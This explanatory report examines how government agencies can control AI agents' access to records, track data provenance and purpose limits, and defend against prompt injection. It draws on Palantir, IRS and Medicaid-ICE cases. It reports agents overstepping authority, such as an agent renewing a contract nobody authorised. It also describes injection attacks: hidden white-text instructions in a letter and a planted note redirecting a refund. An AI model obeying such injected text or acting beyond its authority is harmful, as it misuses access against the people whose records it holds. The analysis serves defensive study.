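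The agency needs ordinary software to limit every search to the caseworker's own county before it runs, or to pass the caseworker's identity to the platform so that the platform applies its own rule. Telling the model to answer only about that county is not enough, because the model may misread the instruction or lose it during a long run.

Markings can also prevent the confused deputy problem. A Logic function in Foundry can run with the permissions of its project (the shared folder containing it) instead of the user's. Even then, according to Palantir, users need access to the markings on the data the function uses. If the agency had given each county's records their own marking, Foundry would have refused the caseworker. A county limit that exists only as a role or a row-level rule doesn't have this explicit protection.

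One customer's experience suggests that row-level rules may instead prevent such a function from working. In a forum post, *AIP Logic can't use Ontology types backed by Restricted Views*, a builder describes switching a function from user permissions to project permissions. The function read data with row-level restrictions, and the platform returned errors and did not publish the function. An error is much safer than an answer that ignores the restrictions, though a single post cannot establish how the platform behaves in general.

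The builder wanted the change so that colleagues could see the function's logs. With user permissions, each person sees only their own logs, and the platform keeps them for 24 hours. With project permissions, everyone with access to the project can see the logs, and the builder can have the platform keep a history of the last 10,000 runs. A team that wants to supervise its agent better therefore has a reason to choose project permissions, even though they don't follow each user's rights. On-behalf-of access should avoid this trade-off, because a supervisor could read a shared log that names both the agent and the caseworker.

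The nightly search still needs a service identity or an owner's rights, because no user is present to delegate theirs. The agency can limit what that identity may do, for example by letting it read death and payment records but not tax returns, and propose suspensions but not make them. It can also apply each caseworker's rights when it sends out the results. Palantir's automations already apply each recipient's permissions to notifications, so one person may receive an alert about a record while another receives nothing. The search could cover the whole state and still show each caseworker only the cases in their own county.

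Keeping the scope narrow can take effort. In another forum post, *[SOLVED] Run automations as a 3rd-party user with restricted scope*, a customer reports that Palantir's guidance advised an unrestricted scope for the initial setup of a service identity. When the customer later narrowed the scope, the next edit to the automation failed because the service identity owned the automation and no longer had permission to change it. The title indicates that the problem was solved, but teams under pressure often leave a setting alone once it works, which here would mean keeping the widest scope available.

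### The argument that a delegated agent adds no new risk

Delegation prevents the confused deputy described above, and it is tempting to conclude that it makes an agent as safe as its user. Set out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. The agent cannot do anything that its user could not do.
2. The user's rights are correct, meaning that they cover what the person's job requires today and nothing more.
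3. The risk depends on which rights someone has, and not on how quickly or widely they use them.

If all three hold, letting the caseworker search through an agent is no riskier than letting the caseworker search directly. The argument is attractive because the agency has already decided who may see what, trained its staff and set penalties for misuse, and all of that would carry over. The agency also would not have to design a second permission system for agents and keep it consistent with the first.

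Suppliers promise something close to the first premise. Microsoft states that an application acting for a signed-in user "can't access anything the signed-in user couldn't access". If an employee, Tom, lets an application read all files, the application can read all the files that Tom can already open.

That promise covers only reading. Palantir's *Access control propagation* explains that when a tool returns rows to a language model, they become ordinary text in the model's prompt, and the row-level rule that filtered them no longer applies. The model can summarise them, change them or pass them on through any output it has. If the agent copies a pensioner's income into a note that staff in every county can open, people without the right to see that figure can now see it, even though the caseworker had the right to read it and the agent broke no access rule. Palantir advises customers to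 add a marking if they need protection to continue after the data is read.

A caseworker could also paste the figure into the wrong note, but they would know what they had pasted. If an agent pastes it, the caseworker may never have seen the figure.

The first premise can also fail when the agent's change triggers another program. Suppose the agent, using only the caseworker's rights, changes a claim's status to "deceased", and this triggers an automation that stops the payment using the rights of the automation's owner. The caseworker may have had no right to stop payments. To rely on the premise, the agency has to check both the agent and everything the agent's changes can trigger.

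#### Speed

The third premise is much weaker, because agencies have long relied on how slowly people work. To use invented figures, a caseworker who opens 60 claims a day would need 833 working days, more than three years, to look at everyone in a county of 50,000. An agent with the same rights that reads ten records a second would finish in about 83 minutes. A supervisor might notice the caseworker's unusual interest in the first week, but the agent could finish before anyone noticed.

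The strength of this objection depends on what the caseworker could do before the agent was introduced. If the platform already let them download the whole county's records as a spreadsheet, an agent would make reading only a little faster. Many platforms offer bulk searches and exports, so an agency should check for these before it attributes the problem to the agent.

Changes to records are different, because a caseworker who suspends payments individually makes a new decision each time. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, uses the term "maximum completed effect" for the most consequential result an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. That might be one wrongly stopped pension for the caseworker, but it could be every pension in the county for an agent that may act alone. The formula *U* ∩ *A*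 doesn't limit the number of changes, so the agency has to add a limit, such as 20 suspensions per request.

#### Breadth of search

People also leave most of their access rights unused. Suppose the caseworker may read all four sets of records for the county and asks why a pensioner's letter came back undelivered. A person would probably check the address register and stop. An agent might also read the pensioner's tax return for a newer address, then look up who else lives there and which benefits they receive. The caseworker is allowed to make each of these searches, but most of them aren't needed to answer the question.

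OpenAI's guide makes a related distinction between having a credential and having authority for a task. In its example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The supplier and the amount are within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to commit the company to a contract.

Ji and colleagues define privilege escalation as any action by an agent beyond the minimum needed for the user's request. By that definition, an agent can exceed its privileges without exceeding its user's permissions. The minimum set of actions is often unknown in advance, as they acknowledge, so an agency can't simply grant the agent permission for those actions alone.

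*AIP Chatbot Studio*, Palantir's description of its chatbot builder, is more optimistic. It states that the platform's controls give a language model access "only to what is necessary to complete a task". But administrators and builders set those controls before the caseworker types anything, so they can at best approximate what tasks of that kind usually need. A caseworker might use the same chatbot, with the same access, for the undelivered letter and for a suspected fraud, although the two call for very different searches.

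### Stale and excessive access on the IRS platform

Auditors can check the second premise, that users' rights are correct. On May 28, 2026, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) published *The IRS Needs to Address Access Control Deficiencies*, an audit of the Enterprise Data Platform at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. The IRS had spent about $178.4 million on the platform over three fiscal years, and by December 2025 it held 46 datasets. Nine of these were not in the plan that the IRS used to decide what to load.

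The auditors looked first at the platform's 14 approved privileged accounts, whose holders can change system settings or install software. IRS policy requires a central system to manage all such accounts and monitor what their holders do, but that system managed none of the 14. It cannot manage accounts outside the IRS network, and the platform runs on the Treasury Department's cloud, which keeps its own directory of users. The platform's managers had recorded the problem in January 2024.

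They told the auditors that a Treasury security centre monitored the accounts instead, but the IRS could not provide evidence of this. A mistake in the manual approval process had also allowed one privileged account to log in without approved access. In October 2025 the IRS introduced a dashboard for monitoring privileged accounts.

The auditors also found people who could still use the platform after the IRS had removed their entitlements, the permissions that justified their access. The public version of the audit redacts their number. They could reach 38 datasets, one of which contained more than 360 million individual taxpayer records, and some had logged in after losing their entitlements. The IRS's access-request system should have notified the platform's team about each removal, but nobody had set up those notifications correctly. The team found the same users in its own review of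 accounts and removed their access immediately.

TIGTA's review of the access logs found no unauthorised access to taxpayer records. The 360 million figure describes what the users could have reached, not what they read. TIGTA counts access as unauthorised only if it is wilful, so the log review's result is consistent with the fact that some people logged in after losing their entitlements.

Four more accounts had been inactive for at least 90 days and should have been disabled. The IRS had to wait for the Treasury to disable them, which it does once a month in a process that takes another two weeks. An unused account could therefore stay open for about four and a half months. The IRS agreed with all four of TIGTA's recommendations, which include connecting the privileged accounts to the central system and notifying the right team when someone's access should end.

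TIGTA audited the platform and the people who use it, not agents, but its findings bear on the "no new risk" argument because delegation takes *U* from the platform's current record of the user's rights. If an agency removes a caseworker's clearance and no one updates the platform's record, the caseworker's agent keeps the old rights, because the software computes *U* ∩ *A* correctly but from an outdated *U*.

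An agent also makes a stale account more useful to its holder. Someone who keeps access by mistake may not know what the 38 datasets contain or how to query them, but with an agent they could ask in plain English. The argument's supporters could fairly reply that the fault lies in account management and that the IRS should fix it with or without agents. That is true, but an agency deciding whether to deploy an agent this year has to consider its accounts as they are now.

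According to TIGTA, the IRS's central system cannot manage users or service accounts outside the IRS network. If the IRS gave an agent a service account in the Treasury cloud, that account would presumably have the same gap in supervision as the 14 privileged accounts, at least until the two networks are connected.

Removing access also takes more than one step when an agent is already running. According to OpenAI's guide, stopping a task may leave a valid token with another service, and revoking a credential does not stop work in progress. In Foundry, functions with extended capabilities can obtain tokens that last up to four hours, but only after administrators add those functions to an approved list. The effect of a leftover token depends on when the platform checks the user's rights. Palantir states that it checks markings at every point of access, so the loss of a marking should take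 effect even while a token is still valid.

Some users have too much access even when their accounts are up to date. In immigration enforcement, for example, new recruits could reportedly open ELITE before completing their background checks. For a supervisor who may read and change every record in the state, *U* contains all of *A*, so *U* ∩ *A* is *A*, and delegation gives the agent the same access as a service identity would.

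Foundry's scoped sessions are a partial remedy. Users choose a subset of their markings when they log in and can see nothing outside it. A supervisor who handles both fraud cases and routine claims could open a session for routine claims only. If the agent's token carried the same restriction, the agent could not read the fraud files. However, some users can work without a scoped session, and these probably include the people with the widest access.

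The agency can rely on delegation to stop the agent from reading records that the platform would not show its user. The agency needs other controls on how many records the agent reads, why it reads them and what happens to the data afterwards.

### Mandatory access control for agents

The rules so far consider each operation separately. At the benefits agency, reading a tax return and sending an email may each be acceptable, but sending an email just after reading a tax return is not. Ji and colleagues designed SEAgent to check such sequences. It applies mandatory access control, meaning that software enforces fixed rules regardless of what the model decides.

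First, someone labels each tool. The labels record whether the tool deals with something local, external or physical; whether it reads, writes or executes; how sensitive it is; whether its results are trustworthy; and whether they are personal. Databases and other agents get simpler labels. At the benefits agency, a tool that opens letters from the public would be labeled external, read-only and "unfiltered", meaning nobody has verified the letters' contents. The suspension tool would be labeled as highly sensitive and able to write.

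SEAgent then follows each run in four steps:

1. It starts a graph with a point for the user, a point for the agent and an arrow between them.
2. Whenever the agent calls a tool, SEAgent adds a point for that call. When the result comes back, it draws an arrow from the tool to the agent, because information has flowed that way.
3. Before each new call, it compares the paths in the graph with its list of rules, starting with the most specific.
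4. The first matching rule decides whether to allow the call, deny it or ask the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.

One SEAgent rule denies any path from an external, unfiltered source to a tool that writes or executes and has moderate or high sensitivity. If the agent opens a letter and then tries to suspend a payment, the path runs from the letter through the agent to the suspension, and SEAgent blocks it. SEAgent applies this rule without interpreting the letter's text, so hidden instructions in the letter cannot create an exception, whereas they might cause a second language model acting as a guard to allow the suspension.

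The same rule would block a legitimate request that follows the same path, such as when a daughter writes to report her father's death and the caseworker asks the agent to suspend his pension. The agency would have to let the caseworker make that change by hand or write a rule that asks for confirmation. But when SEAgent asks for confirmation, it lets users choose "always allow this pattern", which creates a permanent exception, so an impatient caseworker could gradually turn a mandatory control into a discretionary one.

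Ji and colleagues tested SEAgent's protection on AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material that the agent reads. They measured its effect on ordinary work with a different set of tasks, API-Bank:

| Measure | Agent without a defence | Agent with SEAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded (AgentDojo) | 39.14% | 0% |
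| Correct tool calls, tasks with one tool (API-Bank) | 70.33% | 74.73% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with two tools | 79.27% | 71.34% |
| Correct tool calls, tasks with three or more tools | 63.43% | 67.91% |
| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks, one or two tools | Not applicable | 0% |
| Harmless tasks flagged as attacks, three or more tools | Not applicable | 5.13% |

An earlier defence, IsolateGPT, also stopped nearly all the AgentDojo attacks, with 0.82% succeeding, but its share of correct tool calls fell to about 37% in tasks with two or more tools. SEAgent's checks took less than a hundredth of a second on average. It raised two false alarms, both when the agent tried to record health data or book an appointment after consulting Wikipedia, which was labelled "unfiltered".

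These are strong results, but they come from separate experiments. A system that blocked every sensitive action would also score 0% on attacks, so the most informative test would measure attacks and completed work on the same tasks. In a version of API-Bank that used SEAgent's memory component, the average share of correct calls fell to 68.29%, from 72.97% without a defence. Ji and colleagues worked through an example of confused deputies that arise between several agents instead of running a large test.

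The protection also depends on the labels. In the experiments, a language model proposed them and people corrected them. A benefits agency would have to label every tool this way and repeat the work whenever a supplier changed one. If someone labelled the letter-opening tool as trusted, the rule above would never apply, and SEAgent would allow the suspension by default. The labels describe tools, databases and agents but not the caseworker's clearance, so the agency would still need the platform's county limit.

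Fixed rules have trouble when the right and wrong actions use the same tool. In *MetaPermit*, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) describe a user, Alice, who asks her agent to refund $1,500 to Bob. While looking through her transactions, the agent finds a planted note telling it to send the money to Eve. Both payments use the same tool and have the same sensitivity and source of information, so a rule that blocks one also blocks the other unless someone has listed every acceptable recipient.

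One system has a language model answer five set questions about each proposed tool call, including whether the tool serves the user's goal and whether the request justifies the call's details. The system then applies fixed rules to the answers and denies any call that no rule allows. In tests with five kinds of attack, it executed no malicious calls, and its decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a language model asked to approve calls directly.

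The questions would let the benefits agency compare each search with the caseworker's reason for asking, which *U* ∩ *A* does not do. The undelivered letter might justify searching the address register but not a neighbour's benefits. The drawback is that the permission check would again depend partly on a model's judgement. If the model wrongly answers that the neighbour's benefits are relevant, the fixed rules will allow the search.

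## Provenance and purpose: where data came from and what it may be used for

Permissions determine whether the platform returns a record to an agent, but not whether the record is accurate or whether the agency may use it for the task at hand. Those questions depend on provenance, the documented history of where a piece of data came from, how it changed and where copies went. They also depend on purpose limits, rules that restrict data to stated uses. An agency cannot enforce a purpose limit without provenance. For example, it can't apply the rules for tax returns to an address unless it can tell that the address came from a tax return.

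### Lineage, citation and attribution

In the case of the undelivered letter, suppose the caseworker at the invented benefits agency asks the agent for the pensioner's newer address. The agent reads 40 rows of address, benefit and tax records. It answers "14 Mill Lane" and links to an entry in the address register. The agency might want to know several things about this answer, and the word "provenance" can refer to any of them:

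| Term | What it identifies | For "14 Mill Lane" | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage | The sources and programs that produced a dataset | Sunday's copy of the register and the program that standardised its street names | Whether the agent used the dataset |
| Citation | The record that an answer points to | The linked entry in the register | Whether the model relied on that entry |
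| Attribution | The inputs that shaped the answer | Possibly a tax return with the same address | Whether those inputs are correct |

A platform can record lineage automatically because an ordinary data-cleaning program has to name the tables it reads. The record often tracks only whole tables, not individual rows. It can show that a table of current addresses was built from the register, but tracing 14 Mill Lane to a single register entry requires an identifier on each row.

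Software can easily confirm that a cited entry exists and contains the same address. But the agent may have taken the address from the tax return and cited the register because the two agree. The caseworker would see a correct citation and not learn that the agent had used tax data, which the agency might not be allowed to use to handle returned mail.

Attribution is much harder to establish. One method is to remove a row from the prompt, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. For 40 rows that means 40 extra runs, and several times as many if the model's answers vary from run to run. The method also misses duplicates. If the register and the tax return both give 14 Mill Lane, removing either one leaves the answer unchanged, even though it depends on the address being in at least one of them. Removing rows in pairs would detect this, but testing every pair of 40 rows takes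 at least 780 runs.

An easier substitute is to keep a list of every row the agent read. The list overstates what shaped the answer, since most of the 40 rows probably had no effect. When an agency has to withdraw data, overstating is safer than understating, because the agency can rule out any run that never read the faulty row or anything derived from it.

### How markings pass through joins

Markings, which restrict who may see data, can also pass to data derived from the original. In Foundry, a table inherits the markings of the tables used to build it, so a join of two tables has every marking that appears on either one.

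Suppose the benefits agency adds a "death" marking to the death register and joins the register with tax returns, which carry a "tax" marking, to find people who apparently signed a return after they died. The joined table carries both markings, so a caseworker who has access to only one of them cannot open it.

The tax marking stays even if the new table drops every tax column and keeps only a yes-or-no column for "signed a return after the recorded death". This makes sense because the column still reveals something from a tax return. The marking would probably be excessive for a table that only counts such cases across the state. The software can't distinguish between these two tables, so someone with permission to remove the marking has to decide whether a table still needs it.

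A language model's free-text summary can lose the markings on its source data. Markings are inherited because the platform records which tables a program reads and which it writes. An agent's search results lose that connection once they are in the prompt, just as they lose row-level rules. Suppose the agent saves the sentence "He signed a tax return in May, so he is probably alive" as a note on a benefit claim. The note gets the claim's protection, but it doesn't get the tax marking, even though it contains tax information, because the platform has no record of a tax table feeding into it.

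The agency could have the software around the model label everything an agent writes with every marking from the data the agent has read. This is safe, but after a long run almost every note would carry almost every marking, and caseworkers could not read the notes on the claims they handle. Alternatively, the agent could save a link to the tax return instead of its contents, so that the platform checks each reader's permission when they open the link. The words "probably alive" in the note would still reveal part of what the return showed.

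### Why access to two records does not settle whether to combine them

Even if markings pass perfectly through every join, a caseworker who is a member of both markings can still open the joined table. The rule cannot let someone read either record while barring them from combining the two.

Combining two records can reveal a fact that neither contains. Suppose some pensioners receive a supplement because they live alone. A caseworker is allowed to read the benefit record to pay the supplement, and the address register to send letters. Together, the two sources show a second adult registered at one pensioner's address, which is grounds for suspecting fraud. But the second adult could be a carer, or a former tenant who never updated the register.

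Experts from government, industry and the nonprofit sector warned in GAO's *The Federal Government Has Increased Its AI Use* (2026) that AI makes it easier to cross-reference datasets, which can reveal sensitive information that none of the datasets contains explicitly. They also warned that AI makes it possible to reuse personal data for purposes other than the original one.

An agent makes it harder to control how records are combined because it can compare rows from two datasets inside its prompt without creating a joined table. A rule that requires approval for new joined tables would therefore not apply. The agency could instead use purpose-based permissions to require a stated purpose for any run that searches both datasets. It would still have to decide which purposes justify combining them, and the law may restrict its choice.

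### The US Privacy Act and computer matching

In the 1960s, officials caused a public outcry by proposing a single federal centre for data that various agencies had collected. *Memorandum Opinion* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026) traces the Privacy Act of 1974 to that dispute. The Act prohibits federal agencies from disclosing people's records without consent, even to one another, unless an exception applies. One exception is a "routine use", which must be compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. An agency that sets up or revises a system of records must also publish a notice of the system's sources, uses and access controls, and give the public at least 30 days to comment.

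In 1988 Congress added rules on computer matching, the computerised comparison of records for purposes such as checking who is eligible for a federal benefit. A federal agency needs a written agreement before it discloses records for such a match. A state agency that receives the records may not copy them or pass them on unless the law requires it or the match depends on it. An agency generally may not stop someone's federal benefit because of a match until it has verified the information independently and given the person notice and a chance to contest it.

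If the invented agency received its death records under one of these agreements, its nightly search for payments made after death would be a fairly clear case of matching. An agent that acted alone on the results would have trouble meeting the verification rule. How the rules apply is less clear when an agent looks up one person in two systems to answer a caseworker's question, or copies a date of death into a note.

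The 1988 law also provides that nothing in it authorises a "national data bank" that combines or links information from different agencies' systems. People sometimes describe this clause as a ban, but it only means that an agency that wants such a data bank has to find its authority elsewhere.

The court applied these rules in June 2026 to SAVE, a Department of Homeland Security system for checking immigration status. In May 2025 the department had extended SAVE to citizens born in the United States, connected it to Social Security records and let users search in bulk. Those records include names, birth dates, deaths and citizenship indicators. Neither the department nor the Social Security Administration published a new notice or invited comments before the changes took effect.

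States then ran their voter lists through the system. It wrongly identified some members of the plaintiff organisations as non-citizens, and they lost their voter registrations as a result. The court found that the agencies knew the citizenship data was unreliable. For example, a Social Security record may still list someone as a foreign national years after they became a citizen. Such an error matters a great deal when the record is used to decide who can vote, even if it may matter little for paying a pension.

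The court vacated the overhaul because it violated the Privacy Act, the Social Security Act and the Administrative Procedure Act. The Justice Department said it would keep defending the use of SAVE to verify citizenship, according to NPR's *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful* (2026). In October, News From The States' *Trump pressed states for info on millions of voters in the midterms* (2026) reported that a federal judge had ruled that the administration's wider project to send voters' information to the department was illegal.

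### The German Constitutional Court on police data analysis

On 16 February 2023, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held that provisions in Hesse and Hamburg allowing police to combine records violated the right to informational self-determination, which protects people's control over how others use their personal data. Police in Hesse used hessenDATA, a platform built on Palantir software, to connect data they already held. Hamburg had passed a similar law but had not yet put such a platform into use.

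The judgment treats reuse and analysis as separate intrusions. Reuse means using data from one police case in another. If the purpose changes, the court asks whether police could lawfully have collected the data again for the new purpose by similarly intrusive means. Analysis needs its own justification because linking records can produce new knowledge about a person, even when police lawfully hold every record.

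The strength of justification required depends on the kind and amount of data and on the methods of analysis. For a serious intrusion, there must be at least an identifiable danger to especially important interests, such as a person's life or liberty. Legislators can set a lower threshold if they restrict the data and methods enough to make the analysis less intrusive. The two states' laws hardly limited the data or the methods, yet they allowed police to run analyses well before an identifiable danger existed.

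The court required legislators to set the essential limits on data and methods in the statute itself. They may leave details to the administration, but they must ensure that it records and publishes the rules it makes. The court voided Hamburg's provision immediately but let Hesse keep using its own, with restrictions, until the end of September 2023 at the latest, to give the state time to write a new one.

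The judgment also identifies self-learning systems as a possible source of more serious intrusion, because they can develop their own patterns, which people may find hard to trace. Agents are difficult to fit into this framework because they choose their searches as they run. A statute can specify which datasets and tools an agent may use, but it cannot easily describe in advance what analysis the agent will do with them.

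The judgment is about German police laws and wouldn't bind a US benefits agency, but its test also applies when a single authority analyses records it already has. The Privacy Act's limits on disclosure largely miss that situation because they apply mainly when an agency gives records to someone else.

### The Medicaid dataset

Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes. In July 2025 the federal agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), agreed to give ICE access to databases covering more than 78 million people, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of California v. U.S. Department of Health and Human Services*. The states that sued, eventually 22, argued that the government had long assured patients it would not use their data this way.

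In August 2025, Judge Vince Chhabria faulted the agencies for changing the purpose of the data without weighing the consequences, though he did not consider such sharing unlawful in itself. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part the PI* (2025) found no sign that the agencies had considered the disruption to Medicaid or a narrower arrangement, such as sharing only the addresses of people in the country illegally.

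The agencies then explained their policy, and in December the judge allowed part of it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) permitted CMS to share the 22 states' data only about people not lawfully residing in the United States, and only their citizenship and immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid ID. If CMS could not separate this information from protected data, it could not share any of it.

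The Privacy Act was little help to the states. The judge noted that it covers only citizens and lawful permanent residents and permits disclosure for law enforcement. Another statute requires agencies to give the Department of Homeland Security information on the identity and location of foreign nationals on request. An exception or another law can therefore allow a particular transfer even when a purpose limit is generally strict.

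CMS went beyond the order within days. The sequence below comes from court filings, a letter that five senators sent in August (Senator Markey's office (2026) published it) and NPR's *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir*, from July:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 7 | CMS sent ICE a file on millions of people, including some living in the country lawfully |
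| January 19 | CMS sent a file on nearly 6,000 refugees in Minnesota, including about 50 US citizens or nationals |
| February 20 | Government lawyers told the states that ICE had not loaded the data into any system officers use, and that they had asked ICE to quarantine it |
| March | The lawyers said the data remained outside enforcement databases, then promised that ICE would delete it |
| June 9 | CMS sent the January 7 file to ICE again, by mistake |
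| July | ICE reported deleting that file, searched more widely a day later and found that six users still had copies of the January 7 dataset |
| July 16 | The states disclosed that ICE had also passed the data to Palantir |

The January 7 file probably went wrong because of how CMS selected people. According to the California Attorney General's office's *Plaintiffs' Motion to Enforce the Third Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), the government explained in March that CMS had sent data on people its database listed as non-citizens. Many non-citizens live in the country lawfully, so this filter could not carry out an order that depended on lawful residence. An agency can enforce a purpose limit automatically only if its data has a reliable field that corresponds to the legal category.

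The government's assurances about quarantine were also narrower than they may have seemed. The lawyers stated that ICE had not loaded the file into its enforcement systems. According to the senators' letter, ICE had already begun converting the file into a format those systems could use. Both statements can be true, but each conversion can create another version of the file that someone later has to find.

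At a hearing on April 30, the government agreed to stop using the 22 states' data for immigration enforcement until the judge clarified the order (Adlin, 2026, *Gov't Pauses Medicaid Data Use For ICE Amid Injunction Fight*). In late May, the judge paused the sharing as well. Less than two weeks later, CMS re-sent the file while trying to share data from states outside the lawsuit. A label on the file that blocked further transfers might have prevented this.

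#### Finding every copy

An ICE official, Alberto Briseno, told the court that the agency knew of no further copies. He added that the searches had shown how technically difficult it was to promise that ICE had found "every possible variation of the file".

Software can find exact copies of a file by its hash, a short code calculated from the contents. If someone deletes a column, sorts the rows or saves the file in another format, the hash changes and the search misses that version. Searching inside files for Medicaid IDs would find more versions, but not extracts without the IDs.

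Palantir told NPR that its customers control their own data and that its employees use a customer's data only to help integrate and analyse it. It said it could confirm that "the dataset in question was purged pursuant to government instruction". The states had asked the government what it did to make sure the data was purged. The government answered that ICE had shared the data in a Microsoft Teams chat and that the data had since been deleted from the chat. Deleting a file from a chat does not remove copies already downloaded, so this answer is weaker evidence than Palantir's confirmation. Neither statement shows whether anyone had made extracts or other derived records, which the senators asked about in August.

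The case is evidence about the data agents would search. Nobody has reported that an agent caused any of these transfers, or that the file reached ELITE, the Palantir tool that ICE officers use to find addresses. But if ICE had loaded the file into a searchable platform, an agent could have returned a protected person's address in an answer that looked like any other. Deleting the file afterwards would not have deleted that answer or any note the agent had saved.

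#### Rulings since August 2026

On September 3 the judge ruled that ICE may not have the Medicaid data of people with valid, unexpired visas, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*. The judge was also sceptical about sharing data on people with temporary protection from deportation. Law360's *Calif. Judge Seeks Clearer Limits On ICE Use Of Medicaid Data* reported that the judge told the states and the government to agree on the order's scope, so more than eight months after the December order they were still working out whose records it covered.

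A federal judge in New York refused to block a related plan for the health department to share aid recipients' information with Homeland Security and other agencies, according to Law360's *NY Judge Won't Block HHS Sharing Of Aid Recipients' Info*. The judge found that the nonprofits challenging the plan had not shown that recipients faced irreparable harm. The decision doesn't establish that the plan is lawful.

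### Tax addresses shared with ICE

In April 2025 the IRS also agreed to share data with ICE. In June ICE requested more than 1.2 million records, and the IRS returned the last known addresses of about 47,000 people, roughly 4% of the number requested. In February 2026 a federal judge wrote that the IRS had broken federal law "approximately 42,695 times" by disclosing addresses.

TIGTA, the inspector general that audited the IRS's data platform, reviewed how the IRS carried out its data-sharing agreement with ICE but not whether the agreement was legal. Its findings, as described in FedScoop's *Watchdog flags security issues with IRS-ICE data-sharing agreement*, concern data protection and the quality of the matches.

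The IRS had reviewed ICE's safeguards for tax information in November 2023 because ICE was already receiving tax data indirectly, through the Justice Department. Some of the problems the IRS found were still unresolved when it transferred the addresses under the new agreement. ICE had not submitted a plan to correct them before signing the agreement. In July 2025 it gave the IRS a list of actions but no date for completing them. ICE also said that it instructs staff not to receive tax information directly, but TIGTA could not verify this.

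TIGTA also found that the IRS could not match ICE's records accurately and consistently because ICE had formatted its data in different ways. Small differences in names and addresses led the IRS to withhold some addresses that may have been correct matches. A false match would do more harm, because the IRS would give ICE the wrong person's address. FedScoop's account gives no figure for either error.

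The matching was automated, but nothing in FedScoop's account suggests that an agent did it. An agent that later searched the results would still depend on the matching. An address labelled "IRS, last known" could come from a weak match or be years old, even though the label looks authoritative. To judge the address, someone would need the match details, the date of the tax record and the legal basis for the disclosure. TIGTA made no recommendations to the IRS but planned to share its concerns with the inspector general for Homeland Security.

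### One address from source to answer

Suppose the benefits agency learns that 14 Mill Lane was wrong. The entry in the register belongs to another man with the same name, and the linking software merged it with the pensioner's record. The agency has to withdraw the address from the pensioner's record and from everything that followed. Whether it can do so depends on what it kept at each stage:

| Stage | What happened to the address | What the agency must keep |
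|---|---|---|
| Source | A clerk entered it in the register on March 3 | The entry number, the date and the purposes for which the register shares its data |
| Copy | The platform copied the register on Sunday | The date and version of the copy |
| Cleaning | A program changed "14 Mill Ln" to "14 Mill Lane" | The program's version, and the entry number on the new row |
| Linking | Software merged the entry with the pensioner's record | The match score, the fields it compared and both original records |
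| Search | The agent read the address along with 39 other rows | The list of rows and the identity of the run |
| Answer | The agent replied to the caseworker and saved a note | A link from the note to the run, and the markings on the data it used |
| Use | The caseworker sent a letter about the pension to 14 Mill Lane | Where the letter and any exported copies went |

The agent's citation would be of limited use here because it leads from one answer back to the register entry, which is correct for the man who lives at 14 Mill Lane. To withdraw the address, the agency has to find every table, run, note and letter that used the entry, so it needs an index that lists them by entry number.

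The agency also has to separate the two men's records and store the fact that they are different people. Otherwise the linking software will probably merge them again after Sunday's copy. The agency then has to correct the saved note and check any later run that read the note, even if that run never read the register.

A withdrawal under a court order would be different, because the address might be accurate but off limits for a particular purpose, as in the Medicaid case. The agency would need the purpose recorded at the source stage to identify which entries the order covers, and it would have to delete the address itself from copies, notes and exports. Its index and its records of the agent's operations should hold entry numbers instead of addresses where possible, so they don't become more copies to delete.

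None of this would get the letter back. A stranger at 14 Mill Lane may have read about the pensioner's income, and the agency can only tell the pensioner what it sent and where.

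## Prompt injection: how text in a record can steer the agent

Prompt injection is text in the material a model reads that the model treats as an instruction. It differs from an ordinary error in a record, such as a wrong address, which misleads an agent much as it would mislead a caseworker. Suppose a letter to the invented benefits agency includes, in white type on a white page, an instruction telling the agent to change the bank details on someone else's claim. A caseworker would not see the instruction and would not obey it if they did, but an agent that reads the letter's text might request the change.

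The person who wrote the letter has no account on the platform and has broken no access rule. But the agent's account may have rights over thousands of records, so the letter can turn the agent into a confused deputy, a program tricked into misusing its access for someone else, without the caseworker knowing.

### Instructions and data in one stream

A few steps into a run, the prompt contains the agency's standing instructions, the tool descriptions, the caseworker's request and rows from several databases. Software converts all of this into one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token from the whole sequence. The software inserts labels that mark which part came from the agency, the user or a tool. But the labels are tokens too, and no separate program enforces them, so the model takes them into account only because it was trained to.

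The software developer Willison (2026) describes research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell into how models tell these parts apart. They found that a passage's style can matter more than its label. Their attacks imitated the way a model writes its own reasoning. When they reworded the attacks to remove that style but keep the meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. Anyone who writes to an agency chooses their own style, so an attacker controls one of the cues a model uses to tell instructions from data.

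### The argument that nobody can fully fix it

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, published a widely reported warning about prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, compares prompt injection with an older attack on databases. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. In an SQL injection, an attacker types part of a query into a form, perhaps in the box for a surname, and a carelessly written program passes it to the database, which runs it.

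The argument has four premises:

1. An injection attack works when a system runs data as if it were an instruction.
2. SQL injection has a complete fix because a database engine processes instructions and data differently. In a parameterised query, the programmer fixes the structure first and the engine inserts the surname as a value. The engine can't run that value as a command, whatever it contains.
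3. A language model does not process the two differently. It only predicts the next token from the text so far.
4. Detecting attacks, training models to give priority to certain instructions and marking text as data all impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. They make attacks less likely but don't rule them out.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully fixed, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Organisations should therefore reduce the likelihood of an attack and the damage it can do. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the system may be a poor use of a language model.

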